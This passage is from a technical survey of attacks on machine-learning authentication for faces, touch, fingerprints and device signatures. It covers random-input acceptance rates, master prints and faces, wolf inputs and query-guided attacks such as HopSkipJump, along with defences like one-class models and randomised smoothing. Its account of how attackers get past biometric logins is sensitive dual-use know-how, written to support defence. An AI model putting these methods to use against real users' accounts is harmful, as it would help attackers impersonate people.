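| Face, linear SVM | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.050 → 0.075 |
| Face, radial SVM | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.040 → 0.040 |
| Face, random forest | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
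| Face, neural network | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.095 → 0.07 |

Retraining with beta noise can block random feature vectors without blocking random raw inputs. For touch with a linear SVM, the retrained system accepted only 1% of random vectors but still accepted 44% of random swipes. The noise misses random raw inputs because their feature vectors occupy so little of the feature space. For touch, they fill less than 0.00026% of the cube. An average user has about 2,600 training swipes, and therefore about 2,600 noise vectors. If these were spread evenly, the chance of even one landing among the random swipes would be below 1%. For face images, the cluster is far smaller, with a volume of about $10^{-390}$.

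The random forest on touch data was a partial exception, since beta noise alone cut its RAR from 0.18 to 0.05. Limits on single features can exclude a distant cluster even if no training sample falls inside it.

The second remedy is easy because the cluster is small. The classifier learns where the cluster is from the added examples, about 310 for a face user and about 2,600 for an average touch user. With these examples, the RAR fell to 0.03 or less in all eight systems. The error rate rose most in relative terms for face users with a linear SVM, from 0.050 to 0.075.

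### What the attacks in the tests had in common with the training

The raw test inputs came from the same random process as those in the training data. The near-zero RARs therefore show that a classifier can learn to reject one known kind of random image, but they give little information about other kinds of image. An image made of large coloured patches, or a photograph of a landscape, may land in a different cluster after feature extraction. The experiments did not test retrained systems on such images.

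The test with random vectors is somewhat stronger, because the training noise followed beta distributions and the attack vectors followed a uniform one. But both generators draw each feature independently and from the whole range, which real features never do. Four features in the touch data record the direction of a swipe and can only be 0 or 1. They take fractional values in both the noise and the attack vectors, so a classifier could reject either kind on those four features alone. The published results don't rule this out. If it did happen, the retrained classifier could be more vulnerable than its AR suggests to an attacker who knew which features were binary.

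Zhao and colleagues conclude that once the AR is below the FPR, a defender can safely use the FPR as the baseline for an attacker's chance of finding an accepted sample. This holds for the uniform attacker, but the touch experiments of Agrawal and colleagues cast doubt on it for an attacker with better information. They trained one GAN on the user's swipes and another on other people's, then added both sets of artificial swipes to the training data with the matching labels. They tried between 100 and 1,000 artificial swipes and used 250, which gave the lowest validation error. For the attack with vectors based on the statistics of other data sets, they used a different generator and different people than for the defence.

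Retraining helped against this attack but did not stop it. The share of attack vectors accepted fell from 24–34% to 9–20%, depending on the classifier, and for uniform random vectors it fell from 9–27% to 4–23%. At 9–20% per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 25–49% of the time. The classifiers also accepted real swipes from other data sets more often than swipes from the data set used in training, and the added samples reduced this too. The FRR was between 2.9% and 4.5% across all classifiers, with and without the GANs. The benefit therefore carries over to an attack the defender did not train on, though much less completely than one might expect from the zeros in the 2020 tables. Nobody has run the same attack against a system retrained with beta noise.

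In a broader experiment with similar results, Steinbuss and Böhm trained SVMs on 16 data sets with artificial outliers from 11 generators, then tested each one on outliers from every generator and on genuine outliers. The classifiers scored much better on the artificial outliers. Uniform outliers in particular tend to lie so far from the real data that a classifier can easily reject them, and Steinbuss and Böhm suspect that this explains most of the gap.

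This objection carries little weight for the random-input attack, because that attacker sends uniform vectors. The objection does hold when people use a low AR as evidence that a classifier is safe in general.

### Training on outliers in other fields

Classifiers for other tasks also give confident answers on inputs unlike anything in their training data, and researchers have developed several ways to train against this. Retraining with labelled noise corresponds to the simplest, which is to add an extra class for outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares such methods on plant diseases, adds a sixth output for outliers to its classifier. It treats the result as a kind of upper bound, because the method assumes that the developer knows during training what the outliers will look like. This is true for a defender against uniform random vectors, but usually not for a defender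 against other chosen inputs.

Outlier exposure, a method from 2018, keeps the original classes and penalises confidence on outliers instead. For $C$ classes with predicted probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$, it adds the loss

$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log p_k(x)$$

for each outlier $x$, which is smallest when all classes are equally likely. With the two classes "accept" and "reject", this pushes the score of a random vector towards one half. If the operator has set the threshold below one half to spare users rejections, the system still lets the vector in. Labelling the noise "reject" pushes the score towards zero and therefore suits authentication better. *AOE* (2026) refines outlier exposure with softer targets that preserve which of the known classes an outlier resembles, but with only two classes there is little of that information to preserve.

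Other variants, which change where the outliers lie, are more relevant to a login system. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines mixture outlier exposure as training on blends $\lambda x_{\text{in}} + (1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}}$ of real samples and outliers. VOS, described in the overview of *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), estimates the distribution of each class and draws outliers from its low-probability regions. In a login system, either method would place negatives closer to the user's samples than beta noise does, which could tighten the boundary there.

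Whether artificial negatives help depends on how far they are from the real data. In Steinbuss and Böhm's tests, the best training outliers resembled the real data and averaged 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Uniform outliers scored 0.26. A generator somewhat like beta noise, which kept every feature more than three standard deviations from its mean, scored only 0.11. But another generator, which stayed close to the real data, also scored 0.11, possibly because its outliers were too close. In authentication, negatives too close to the user's data will cause more genuine logins to fail. *BootOOD* (2025) tries to avoid this conflict by giving outlier detection its own output, separate from the main classifier.

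All these methods depend on how well the artificial outliers represent the ones that arrive later. *GAFD-CC* (2025) identifies bias towards the kinds of outlier seen in training as a central weakness of the approach. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured a similar effect on image classifiers. Selecting the features that best exposed one set of outliers improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others.

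They also found that no choice of negatives helps when the network's features don't distinguish outliers from ordinary images. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs. A distance-based detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats. On larger networks, even a linear classifier trained on both ordinary images and outliers could not separate the harder sets cleanly. Raw-input negatives have the same limit. They work against random pixels because FaceNet maps those images to a cluster away from every user. If an extractor maps an artificial image to the same place as the user's photographs, the classifier behind it can't reject one without rejecting the other.

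### If an attacker can change the labels

Retraining gives the attacker a new target, the noise labels, because the defense works only if they are correct. Zhao and colleagues warn that an attacker who could label beta noise "accept" would expand the acceptance region to nearly 100% of the feature space. They did not measure this, but the density argument supports it. With the label reversed, the ideal classifier accepts wherever $p(x) + q(x) > r(x)$. The noise density $q$ is above zero throughout the cube, and other people's samples fill almost none of it, so the classifier would accept nearly everything.

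The attacker may not need access to the noise generator, because some systems keep learning from new samples after enrolment. An attacker who can slip in samples under the user's name could gradually make the training samples more varied. As in the experiments with artificial data, this could raise the user's AR while barely changing the error rates, so an operator who watches only the error rates could miss the attack. Zhao and colleagues did not test systems that update themselves. Operators of such systems can repeat the AR measurement after every update. It needs no new data from users, and the first few random vectors will reveal a region that has grown to cover most of the cube.

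## Distance thresholds and one-class models

Retraining with artificial negatives leaves the learning algorithm to infer the boundary of the acceptance region from scattered noise vectors. A designer can instead choose a model that cannot accept anything far from the user's samples. The simplest stores a template and accepts only vectors within a set distance of it. One-class models also limit the acceptance region, but they learn a more flexible shape for it from the user's samples alone. A two-class model has no such limit, because it only divides the space between the user and everyone else.

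Closed regions of this kind stop uniform random vectors. They do much less against inputs that resemble real faces or fingerprints.

### Blind guesses against a distance ball

Pagnin, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2014), in *On the Leakage of Information in Biometric Authentication*, studied an attacker who submits random strings to a matcher that tolerates up to $\varepsilon$ wrong symbols out of $n$. The accepted strings form a ball around the template. If the symbols are bits, the ball's share of all possible strings is

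$$V = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=0}^{\varepsilon}\binom{n}{i},$$

where each term of the sum counts the strings with exactly $i$ wrong bits.

Suppose the template has 256 bits and the matcher tolerates 64 errors. A random string has 128 wrong bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so to be accepted it must be at least eight standard deviations closer to the template than average. The formula gives $V \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-16}$. With 512 bits and 128 tolerated errors, $V$ falls to about $5 \times 10^{-31}$. The argument depends on this exponential decline, which requires the tolerated share of errors to stay below one half. A matcher that tolerated 128 errors in 256 bits would accept just over half of all strings.

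An attacker can do slightly better than random guessing by spacing the guesses so that no two cover the same part of the space. Pagnin and colleagues connect this to the set-covering problem, the search for the fewest sets that together cover a whole space. But even a perfect arrangement needs at least $1/V$ guesses to cover the space, which is about $4 \times 10^{15}$ for the 256-bit template.

Face systems usually compare vectors by cosine similarity,

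$$\cos(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the new vector $x$ and the template $t$ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a random direction in $n$ dimensions, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 512 dimensions, that is 0.044. A threshold of 0.3 therefore lies 6.8 standard deviations above the mean, and a random direction passes it with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-12}$. At three seconds per attempt, the first success would take some 48,000 years on average.

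That calculation assumes coordinates centred on zero. If a system first rescales its features to lie between 0 and 1, no vector has negative coordinates. A uniform random vector then has a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with a template whose values are spread evenly over the range, so a threshold of 0.3 would accept almost all random vectors. A distance rule protects the user only if its threshold suits the coordinates, and even then an operator should measure the AR.

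### Regions learned from the user's samples

A ball treats every direction alike, although a user's samples may vary a lot in one feature and hardly at all in another. A density threshold adapts to this. The defender estimates the density $p(x)$ of the user's samples and accepts $x$ only where $p(x) \ge t$. Since a density integrates to at most 1 over the cube, the acceptance region $A$ satisfies

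$$1 \;\ge\; \int_A p(x)\,dx \;\ge\; t \cdot \text{AR}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{AR} \le \frac{1}{t}.$$

A threshold of one million guarantees an AR of at most one in a million, without any testing on random vectors. The guarantee holds even when the density estimate is poor, though a poor estimate causes more errors on real people.

The one-class SVM reaches a similar result without estimating a density. With a radial kernel, its score is

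$$s(x) = \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2} - \rho,$$

where the $x_i$ are samples from the user, the weights $a_i$ are positive, $\gamma$ sets how quickly each sample's influence fades, and $\rho$ is a positive constant. Far from all the samples the sum vanishes, the score approaches $-\rho$, and the model rejects.

The two-class radial SVM has almost the same formula, but its weights can have either sign, and so can the constant that replaces $-\rho$. If the constant is above the threshold, the model accepts everything that is far enough from the training data. This could explain why a classifier with a curved boundary accepted 41% of random vectors on the touch data, though the published results don't include the constants.

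Zhao and colleagues expected one-class models to have a small AR if they work like distance matchers, but left testing this to future work. They also expected multi-class models, which assign each vector to one of $n$ users, to have a lower AR. If every vector goes to exactly one user, the ARs add up to 1 and average $1/n$. With 100 users the average is still 0.01, and one user's AR can be far larger.

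### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become highly confident far from the training data, where a one-class model would reject the input. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the gap between the class scores grows linearly with distance, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1. Under a mild condition on the network's weights, this happens in almost every direction.

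Whether the leading class is "accept" or "reject" depends on the direction. Where it is "accept", a stricter threshold doesn't help, because at some distance the network's confidence exceeds any threshold below 1. Similarly, the AR of some of the neural networks in the 2020 experiment barely changed as the threshold rose.

Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores a vector by its closeness to the training samples, assigns each of its $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$ when the vector is far from those samples. With only "accept" and "reject", each probability is close to one half, so any threshold on the "accept" probability clearly above one half rejects such vectors.

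The theorem on ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to the cube. Hein and colleagues therefore tested whether the same effect occurs in image classifiers, where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. They scaled up random noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, then projected the values back into the permitted range. On four image collections, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7–99.9% of the resulting images.

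They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the average confidence on fresh noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes. But when they searched near each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, the average rose to 0.985. A second method, which trains on these worst cases, reduced that to 0.112 without raising the error rate on ordinary photographs. However, on a collection of house numbers, half of the scaled and projected noise images still received more than 95% confidence.

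A classifier can therefore pass a test with random vectors even though an attacker who searches near those vectors can find inputs it classifies confidently. This is a reason, at least for neural networks, to prefer a region whose formula guarantees that it is closed over one closed through training.

### Combining one-class and two-class models

Two-class models use other people's samples to learn which features distinguish the user, while one-class models reject vectors unlike the user's own samples. A designer can combine them by accepting a vector only if both models accept it. The combined AR is then at most the smaller of the two ARs, and the combined FRR is at most the sum of the two FRRs.

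*Improving the security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (2019) describes a less rigid combination for detecting manipulated photographs. Three models score each image in parallel: a two-class model, a one-class model trained on untouched images, and a one-class model trained on manipulated images. A final classifier, trained on untouched images, decides from the three scores. In a login system, the user's samples would replace the untouched images, and other people's samples would replace the manipulated ones.

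A final classifier that accepts only combinations of scores typical of genuine samples can reject scores that are too high as well as too low. This would stop the very high-scoring random vectors that a linear SVM accepts.

The same work explains why a one-class model alone is less accurate when nobody attacks. The model learns its boundary without examples from the other class, which would show where the boundary needs to be tight, so it accepts some manipulated images. In authentication, this would mean a higher FPR for people who resemble the user.

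### What a closed region costs legitimate users

Zhao and colleagues compared a cosine matcher with a linear SVM, a radial SVM and a random forest on artificial data for 50 users with 50 features. The matcher's template was the average of a user's training samples. Its AR was near zero, unlike the trained classifiers', but its EER was higher than theirs. Its threshold also needed finer tuning, because both error rates changed sharply within a narrow range. The features averaged about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a uniform random vector has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8 with a typical template. The threshold must be higher than that to reject such vectors.

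A plain cosine matcher gives no extra weight to the features that distinguish people best, which probably accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. For faces, the feature extractor can apply that weighting before the comparison. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested six recent face recognition models that compare vectors by cosine similarity. On three collections of real photographs, the scores for two pictures of the same person were well separated from those for different people. The loss of accuracy in the artificial test is therefore weak evidence about modern face systems. It is a greater concern for gait and touch, where engineers choose the features without training them for comparison by distance.

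Neither experiment measures how many users a tight region locks out as their faces age or their habits change. In a simple model, 512 features vary independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the operator sets a distance threshold that refuses 5% of the user's samples. The squared distance from the template averages $512\sigma^2$ with a standard deviation of $32\sigma^2$, so the threshold lies at about $565\sigma^2$. If the user's average then shifts by $0.32\sigma$ on every feature, the mean squared distance rises to the threshold and the system refuses about half of the user's genuine logins. With 27 features, it takes a shift of about $0.7\sigma$ on every feature to reach the same refusal rate.

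Real features don't vary independently, and they rarely all drift at once, but the model still shows a qualitative difference. Drift in any direction moves a user out of a ball, whereas only drift towards the boundary affects a linear two-class model. An operator can keep the ball around the user by updating the template with each accepted login, but then an attacker who gets in once can influence the template.

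### Inputs that resemble real samples

The success rate of $2 \times 10^{-12}$ applies to an attacker who picks directions at random. An attacker who submits photographs of strangers succeeds at a rate equal to the FPR, however small the ball is. At the FPR of one in 10,000 that NIST permits, this attacker succeeds 50 million times as often.

The gap exists because real samples cluster. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* cites published estimates that a biometric sample contains 46 bits of information for face images, 82 for fingerprints described by their ridge points and 249 for iris codes. A 512-byte face vector takes up 4,096 bits, so most possible vectors correspond to no face. The paper's security limits assume evenly distributed templates, and it acknowledges that an uneven distribution would make an attack faster.

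An attacker's chance of being accepted rises further if the service searches its whole database for a match without asking for a username. With 10,000 enrolled users and a one in 10,000 chance of a false match per comparison, a stranger's photograph matches at least one user about 63% of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent.

### The best single input

Some inputs match far more users than average. Biometrics researchers call them wolves, and call the users who are easy to impersonate lambs. Une, Otsuka and Imai proposed the wolf attack probability (WAP) as a measure of this danger, and Inuma, Otsuka and Imai (2009), in *A new framework for constructing matching algorithms secure against the wolf attack*, built a defence around it. For $N$ users,

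$$\text{WAP} = \max_{w}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \Pr[\text{the system accepts } w \text{ as user } u].$$

The WAP is the highest possible chance of success in one attempt for an attacker who knows the algorithms completely but has no information about the target's biometric data. The maximum covers every possible input $w$, including ones that no human body could produce.

The AR averages over inputs for one user, and the WAP averages over users for the worst input. Since a maximum is never below an average, the WAP is at least as high as the average AR. For the face system with a random forest, the WAP was therefore at least 0.78 before retraining. A low AR doesn't guarantee a low WAP. For example, if a thousand users each had a region that filled a trillionth of the cube, and all these regions overlapped at one point, the WAP would be 1.

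Inuma and colleagues trace the weakness to the fixed threshold. When an input's distances to other people's templates vary widely, more of them fall below a fixed threshold. They therefore set a separate threshold for each input. If $P_s(x)$ is the share of users whose templates lie within distance $x$ of the input $s$, the system uses the largest threshold $x$ for which $P_s(x)$ stays below a chosen limit $\delta$, so no input can match a larger share of users than $\delta$.

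If an input's distances follow a normal distribution with mean $m_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the threshold becomes

$$\tau_s = m_s + \alpha\,\sigma_s,$$

with the same $\alpha$ for every input. Take an ordinary input with a mean distance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\alpha = -3.09$, its threshold is about 0.35, and it matches one user in a thousand. A wolf with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.10 would match about 6% of users at that threshold. The adjusted rule lowers its threshold to 0.19, which brings it back to one in a thousand.

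Users whose own samples behave like wolves are more likely to be rejected, since they have to come much closer to their templates than other people do. Inuma and colleagues accept these rejections as unavoidable and acknowledge the concern that the FRR could become extremely high. In the normal case, they show that a suitable $\alpha$ keeps both error rates close to the WAP. Their guarantee assumes complete knowledge of the distances for every input, but a real operator has to estimate them from a sample of templates. To confirm that an input matches fewer than one user in 10,000, the operator would need tens of thousands of templates and a quick way to compare each login with them. The proof appeared in an unreviewed symposium paper that included no test on biometric data.

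### Master fingerprints

Nobody can try every input, so in practice the best input found so far gives only a lower bound on the WAP. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, trained a neural network to produce fingerprint images and searched its outputs for images that matched as many people as possible. The images they found matched 23% of the people in the data set at an FMR of 0.1%, and 77% at an FMR of 1%.

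The attack targeted systems with small sensors, such as those in phones, which capture only part of a finger. These systems store several partial prints, here twelve per identity, and accept a new print if it matches any of them. If the twelve comparisons were independent, an ordinary stranger's print would match about 1.2% of people at an FMR of 0.1%, and about 11% at 1%. Storing several partial prints therefore explains part of the attack's success, but searching for a good image raised the match rate to about 19 times this baseline at an FMR of 0.1% and about 7 times at 1%.

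Tightening the threshold enough to cut the false match rate (FMR) tenfold reduced the attack's success by a factor of only 3.3. A larger sensor would address the cause more directly, because whole fingerprints differ more from one another than fragments do.

Limits on attempts also protect less when an attacker can prepare several complementary images. If a system locks after three attempts, the attacker can use a different master print for each one. *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) describes sets chosen to match as many people as possible within a given number of tries, and reports significantly better results than with images produced one at a time.

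### Master faces and the reply

For faces, the evidence is more disputed. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) used a similar search against three face recognition systems. In some cases, a single artificial face matched more than 20% of the people in LFW, a widely used collection of photographs. An extended version, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022), covers six models for ordinary photographs and two for 3D scans. One of its 3D faces matched more than 32% of the people in a 3D data set.

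Terhörst and colleagues tested the images published by the 2021 work and by another group on six models from 2019 to 2021 that had not been used to create them. At an FMR of one in a thousand, the images matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, whereas the 2021 work had reported 17–22% at the same setting for people not used in the search. The test collections were also larger, with more than 5,000 people in LFW alone. At a very lenient FMR of about 10%, the other group's images matched only 3–9% of photographs, no more than an ordinary stranger's photograph would.

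This is good evidence that a master face made for one model rarely works on another. We can infer less from it about an attacker who can make new master faces for the model under attack, because Terhörst and colleagues reused old images and did not repeat the search on the six newer models. They limit their conclusion to attacks that are not optimised for the deployed system. Many developers use a public feature extractor, as Zhao and colleagues did with FaceNet, and an attacker can obtain the same one.

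Terhörst and colleagues also calculated how well a master face could work if a model separated people perfectly. Every pair of people must then be farther apart than the matching threshold $r$, while the master face must lie within $r$ of as many of them as possible. In two dimensions, with $r = 0.4$ on a circle of radius 1, it can match at most 12.5% of people, and in three dimensions at most 7.5%. They computed cases with 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated to larger ones, where the share becomes negligible.

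The direction of this result is plausible, but its assumptions rule out the weakness that master faces exploit. The faces from the 2021 search mostly looked very old or very young, which suggests that the earlier models mapped such faces close together. An operator can check whether any age group or other part of the population has an unusually high FMR, since a low average can conceal it.

Another defence makes realistic inputs useless by moving the comparison into a different space. In cancellable biometrics, a transformation combines the feature vector with a token that belongs to the user, and only the result is stored. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* notes that randomised transformations can produce templates that are effectively uniformly distributed. An attacker without the token can't work out where a master face would land and has to guess, and the small volume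 of the ball makes a correct guess very unlikely. This protection requires that the attacker can't use the token, even indirectly. If the server holds the token and applies it to any features it receives, a master face is transformed in the same way as a genuine one and can match as before. Leaving the token with the user avoids this, but the login then depends on something the user can lose.

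## Guided attacks on face and device authentication

Guided attackers learn from the system's answers, whereas an attacker can prepare a master face in advance and learn nothing from them. Even a bare rejection is informative to an attacker who knows what they changed since the last accepted input.

Garcia and colleagues built their 2018 attack on this and tried it on face login and on a system that recognises computers by their USB timing. In 2021, several of the same researchers attacked three device authentication systems. In both studies, the researchers also tried defences. Extra negative examples stopped random images but often failed against the guided attack. Randomised smoothing, in which a classifier votes on many noisy copies of an input, did better on the one system where they tried it, though the improvement was smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

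### Learning from one's own account

The 2018 attacker trains a substitute model on samples that the system accepted or refused under the attacker's own username. To collect refusals, they distort their own samples more and more until the system rejects them. LIME, a tool developers normally use to explain a model's decisions, then fits a simple linear model around one sample and ranks the features that count for or against it. The attacker changes the most important ones and submits the result under other people's usernames.

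This attack needs no sample from a victim, but the attacker can't choose the victim. It succeeds when the altered sample happens to match an account whose username the attacker knows. The refusals in the first stage are all on the attacker's own account, so they don't trigger a lockout that counts failures on the victim's account.

### Face classifiers with extra negative examples

For the face tests, Garcia and colleagues used FaceNet features from 15 photographs of each of 50 people. They trained an SVM, a random forest and a neural network, none of which confused any two people on the held-out photographs. Each attacker knew 15 of the 50 usernames. Attackers altered either the pixels of their own photograph or a short vector that a generative network turned into a new, realistic face.

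The first defence added a class called "other", made up of random-pixel images. The second added a further class of artificial faces. To make them, the defender used the generative network to encode one photograph of each person, drew new vectors from the range of the resulting vectors and decoded them into images. The attacker used the same network, an advantage a real defender can't count on.

The table shows the share of attackers who got in as at least one other person, using the version of the attack with LIME.

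| Classifier | What the attacker altered | No added negatives | Random images | Random images and artificial faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Pixels | 80% | 27% | 7% |
| SVM | Generated face | 87% | 87% | 20% |
| Random forest | Pixels | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Random forest | Generated face | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Neural network | Pixels | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Neural network | Generated face | 87% | 87% | 93% |

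All three classifiers rejected every purely random image when their negative training examples included random images. The same examples made almost no difference against attackers who used generated faces. Altered faces lie outside the small cluster that random images occupy in the feature space.

Artificial faces protected the SVM well but barely helped the random forest, even though the random forest had gained the most from retraining with beta noise in the 2020 experiments. A defender therefore can't assume that classifiers will rank the same way against guided attacks as they do by AR after retraining. Small differences in the table mean little, since each attacker accounts for almost seven percentage points.

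### What the 93% counts

The 2018 paper reports that attackers can get past defended models with 93% success in as few as 100 queries. This result comes from the random forest with both defences, where attackers who used generated faces without LIME needed 102 queries on average. The success rate means that 14 of 15 attackers got into at least one account, and it doesn't distinguish those who got into one from those who got into all of them.

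Random images also had a success rate of 93% against the undefended neural network, after only 11 to 13 queries on average. But nearly all the attackers were getting into the same account. Zhao and colleagues had found that random images produce almost identical feature vectors. A classifier that assigns every image to one of the enrolled people will therefore assign them all to the same person. If that person is among the 15 known users, the other 14 can impersonate them, which gives a success rate of 93%. If the attackers had known a different random selection of 15 usernames, there would have been a 70% chance that it left this person out and that none of them succeeded.

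The guided attack usually took 100 to 160 queries, but its victims were spread across the system. It therefore puts many users at risk, whereas random images endanger one. The percentage of successful attackers does not show this difference.

The paper's abstract also reports fewer than 130 queries for faces and fewer than 100 for computers. The face figure fits most of the undefended configurations. For computers, the guided attack averaged 112 queries without LIME and succeeded for five of seven attackers. With LIME, it averaged 133 and succeeded for four. Only a cruder attack took fewer than 100. The USB system decides by a vote over several samples, and this attack fills the vote with copies of one sample. An operator can stop it by refusing a series of samples that vary too little.

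The guided attack also worked on a commercial face recognition service, Face++. The researchers connected the service to a program that returned only "yes" or "no", and enrolled the same 50 people. Random images failed, but the guided attack succeeded for 53% of attackers without LIME and 60% with it, after about 160 queries. The test is from 2018, so the current service may behave differently.

### Three systems that recognise devices

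Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues (2021) used a more informative measure in *Brittle Features of Device Authentication*. Every device attacks every other device, and the success rate is the share of attacker–victim pairs in which the attack works. They call this the false positive rate (FPR), but it differs from the FPR on genuine samples, which was between 0% and 1% in these systems.

The first target was a newer build of the USB system, which used a separate random forest for each of nine computers of the same make and model. The second, GTID, sorts the intervals between a device's network packets into a histogram of 300 features and uses neural networks to recognise the device. The third, WDTF, derives signatures from the messages a wireless device sends when it looks for networks, and compares them by distance.

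The researchers used two attacks that use only the system's decisions. QuickFuzz makes increasingly large random changes to a few features of the attacker's own signature until the system no longer recognises the attacker. It then tries the result under other names. HopSkipJump, an existing attack on image classifiers, uses a series of decisions to estimate which direction leads across the decision boundary.

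| System | Devices | Random inputs | QuickFuzz, 100 → 500 queries | HopSkipJump, 100 → 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB | 9 | 0% | 10% → 24% | 3% → 40% |
| GTID | about 13 | 7% | 12% → 24% | 0% → 6% |
| WDTF | 4 | 25% | 11% → 17% | 25% → 67% |

The USB system rejected every random input but let guided attackers in for up to 40% of pairs. An operator who tested it only with random inputs would have thought it safe. The 0% acceptance rate for random inputs does not measure AR, because those inputs covered only the range of values in the attacker's own signatures.

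The tests used few devices. Four devices make 12 ordered pairs, so the 67% for WDTF means the attack succeeded on about eight of them. The query counts also leave out tuning, which took 500 to 3,000 extra queries for HopSkipJump and 5 to 20 for QuickFuzz. A first HopSkipJump attack with a budget of 500 queries would therefore have taken 1,000 to 3,500 in total, although an attacker could presumably reuse the settings.

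In *Less is More* (2023), Garcia, Chen and colleagues made HopSkipJump search in fewer dimensions, which roughly doubled its success rate on image classifiers and produced inputs closer to real images. If the same method works on device signatures, the 2021 results understate what an attacker can do with 500 queries.

Some devices were much easier to impersonate than others, and which ones were vulnerable depended on the attack. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports a related weakness in radio fingerprinting, which recognises a transmitter by small hardware imperfections. Even without an attacker, these systems often mistake a device for one specific other device when conditions change.

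### How far the accepted inputs lie from real signatures

Whether a distance threshold or a one-class model would stop guided attacks depends on where the successful inputs lie. Garcia and colleagues measured how far each attack moved a signature, as a percentage of the signature's length.

| System | QuickFuzz | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| USB | 169% | 8% |
| GTID | 255% | 66% |
| WDTF | 2% | 94% |

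These averages cover widely scattered values, but an input that differs from a genuine signature by two and a half times that signature's length is unlikely to resemble any real device, and a closed acceptance region would probably exclude it. Among nine identical computers, though, an input that differs from one machine's signature by only 8% may fall inside any region wide enough for the genuine machine next to it. On the USB system, a closed region might therefore stop most QuickFuzz attacks but few HopSkipJump attacks. WDTF already decides by distance and had the highest attack success rate of the three, so a distance rule does not guarantee protection if its threshold is loose.

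The researchers also tried to detect attack inputs by their local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent directions the data varies in around a point. Attack inputs mostly scored at least as high as genuine signatures. On the USB system, however, the scores for HopSkipJump fluctuated between the two levels, so a detector based on this measure would have missed many of its inputs.

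### Removing the weak features

If attackers exploit only certain features, a designer might consider dropping them. This seems plausible from the 2021 results, in which LIME attributed each successful USB attack to at most five of the 29 features, and only a handful of GTID's 300 features mattered in any one attack.

The handful of features that mattered varied with the victim and the attack. One USB victim fell to changes in features 12, 18, 23 and 24, while other victims fell to other combinations. For one iPhone in the GTID test, HopSkipJump relied on the middle of the histogram and QuickFuzz on its edges. Removing every feature that helped any attack against any victim could leave too few to recognise anyone. In the USB system, Garcia and colleagues single out only features 26, 27 and 28 as never used.

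Removing the exploited features would not necessarily leave strong ones. An attacker stops at the first combination that works, so a feature that nobody attacked may be just as easy to exploit. Information gain, a standard measure of how much a feature helps to tell devices apart, did not predict which features attackers exploited.

Garcia and colleagues reached this conclusion from LIME's explanations and did not retrain the systems on fewer features. LIME only approximates the classifier near one input, so individual attributions may be wrong. But the argument depends only on the attributions differing, not on any one of them being correct.

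### How randomised smoothing works

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, introduced the version of smoothing that the device researchers adopted. This version changes the classifier's training and decision rule but not its features.

During training, the developer adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of each sample and keeps the sample's label. A noisy signature from the user's device therefore keeps the user's label, whereas the beta noise described earlier is labeled "reject". Noise with the user's label teaches the classifier to tolerate variation but does not shrink the acceptance region.

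At login, the system makes many noisy copies of the submitted vector $x$, classifies each one and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \Pr[f(x+\eta) = c], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Training on noise matters because the vote is reliable only if the classifier usually labels the individual noisy inputs correctly. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) applied smoothing to voices and identified the underlying classifier's tolerance of such noise as the main condition for smoothing to work.

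Suppose a share $p$ of the noisy copies, greater than one half, gets the winning answer. Moving $x$ by a distance $d$ also moves the cloud of copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the vote can't change too abruptly. In the worst case, the winning share falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. This share reaches one half when $d$ equals

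$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

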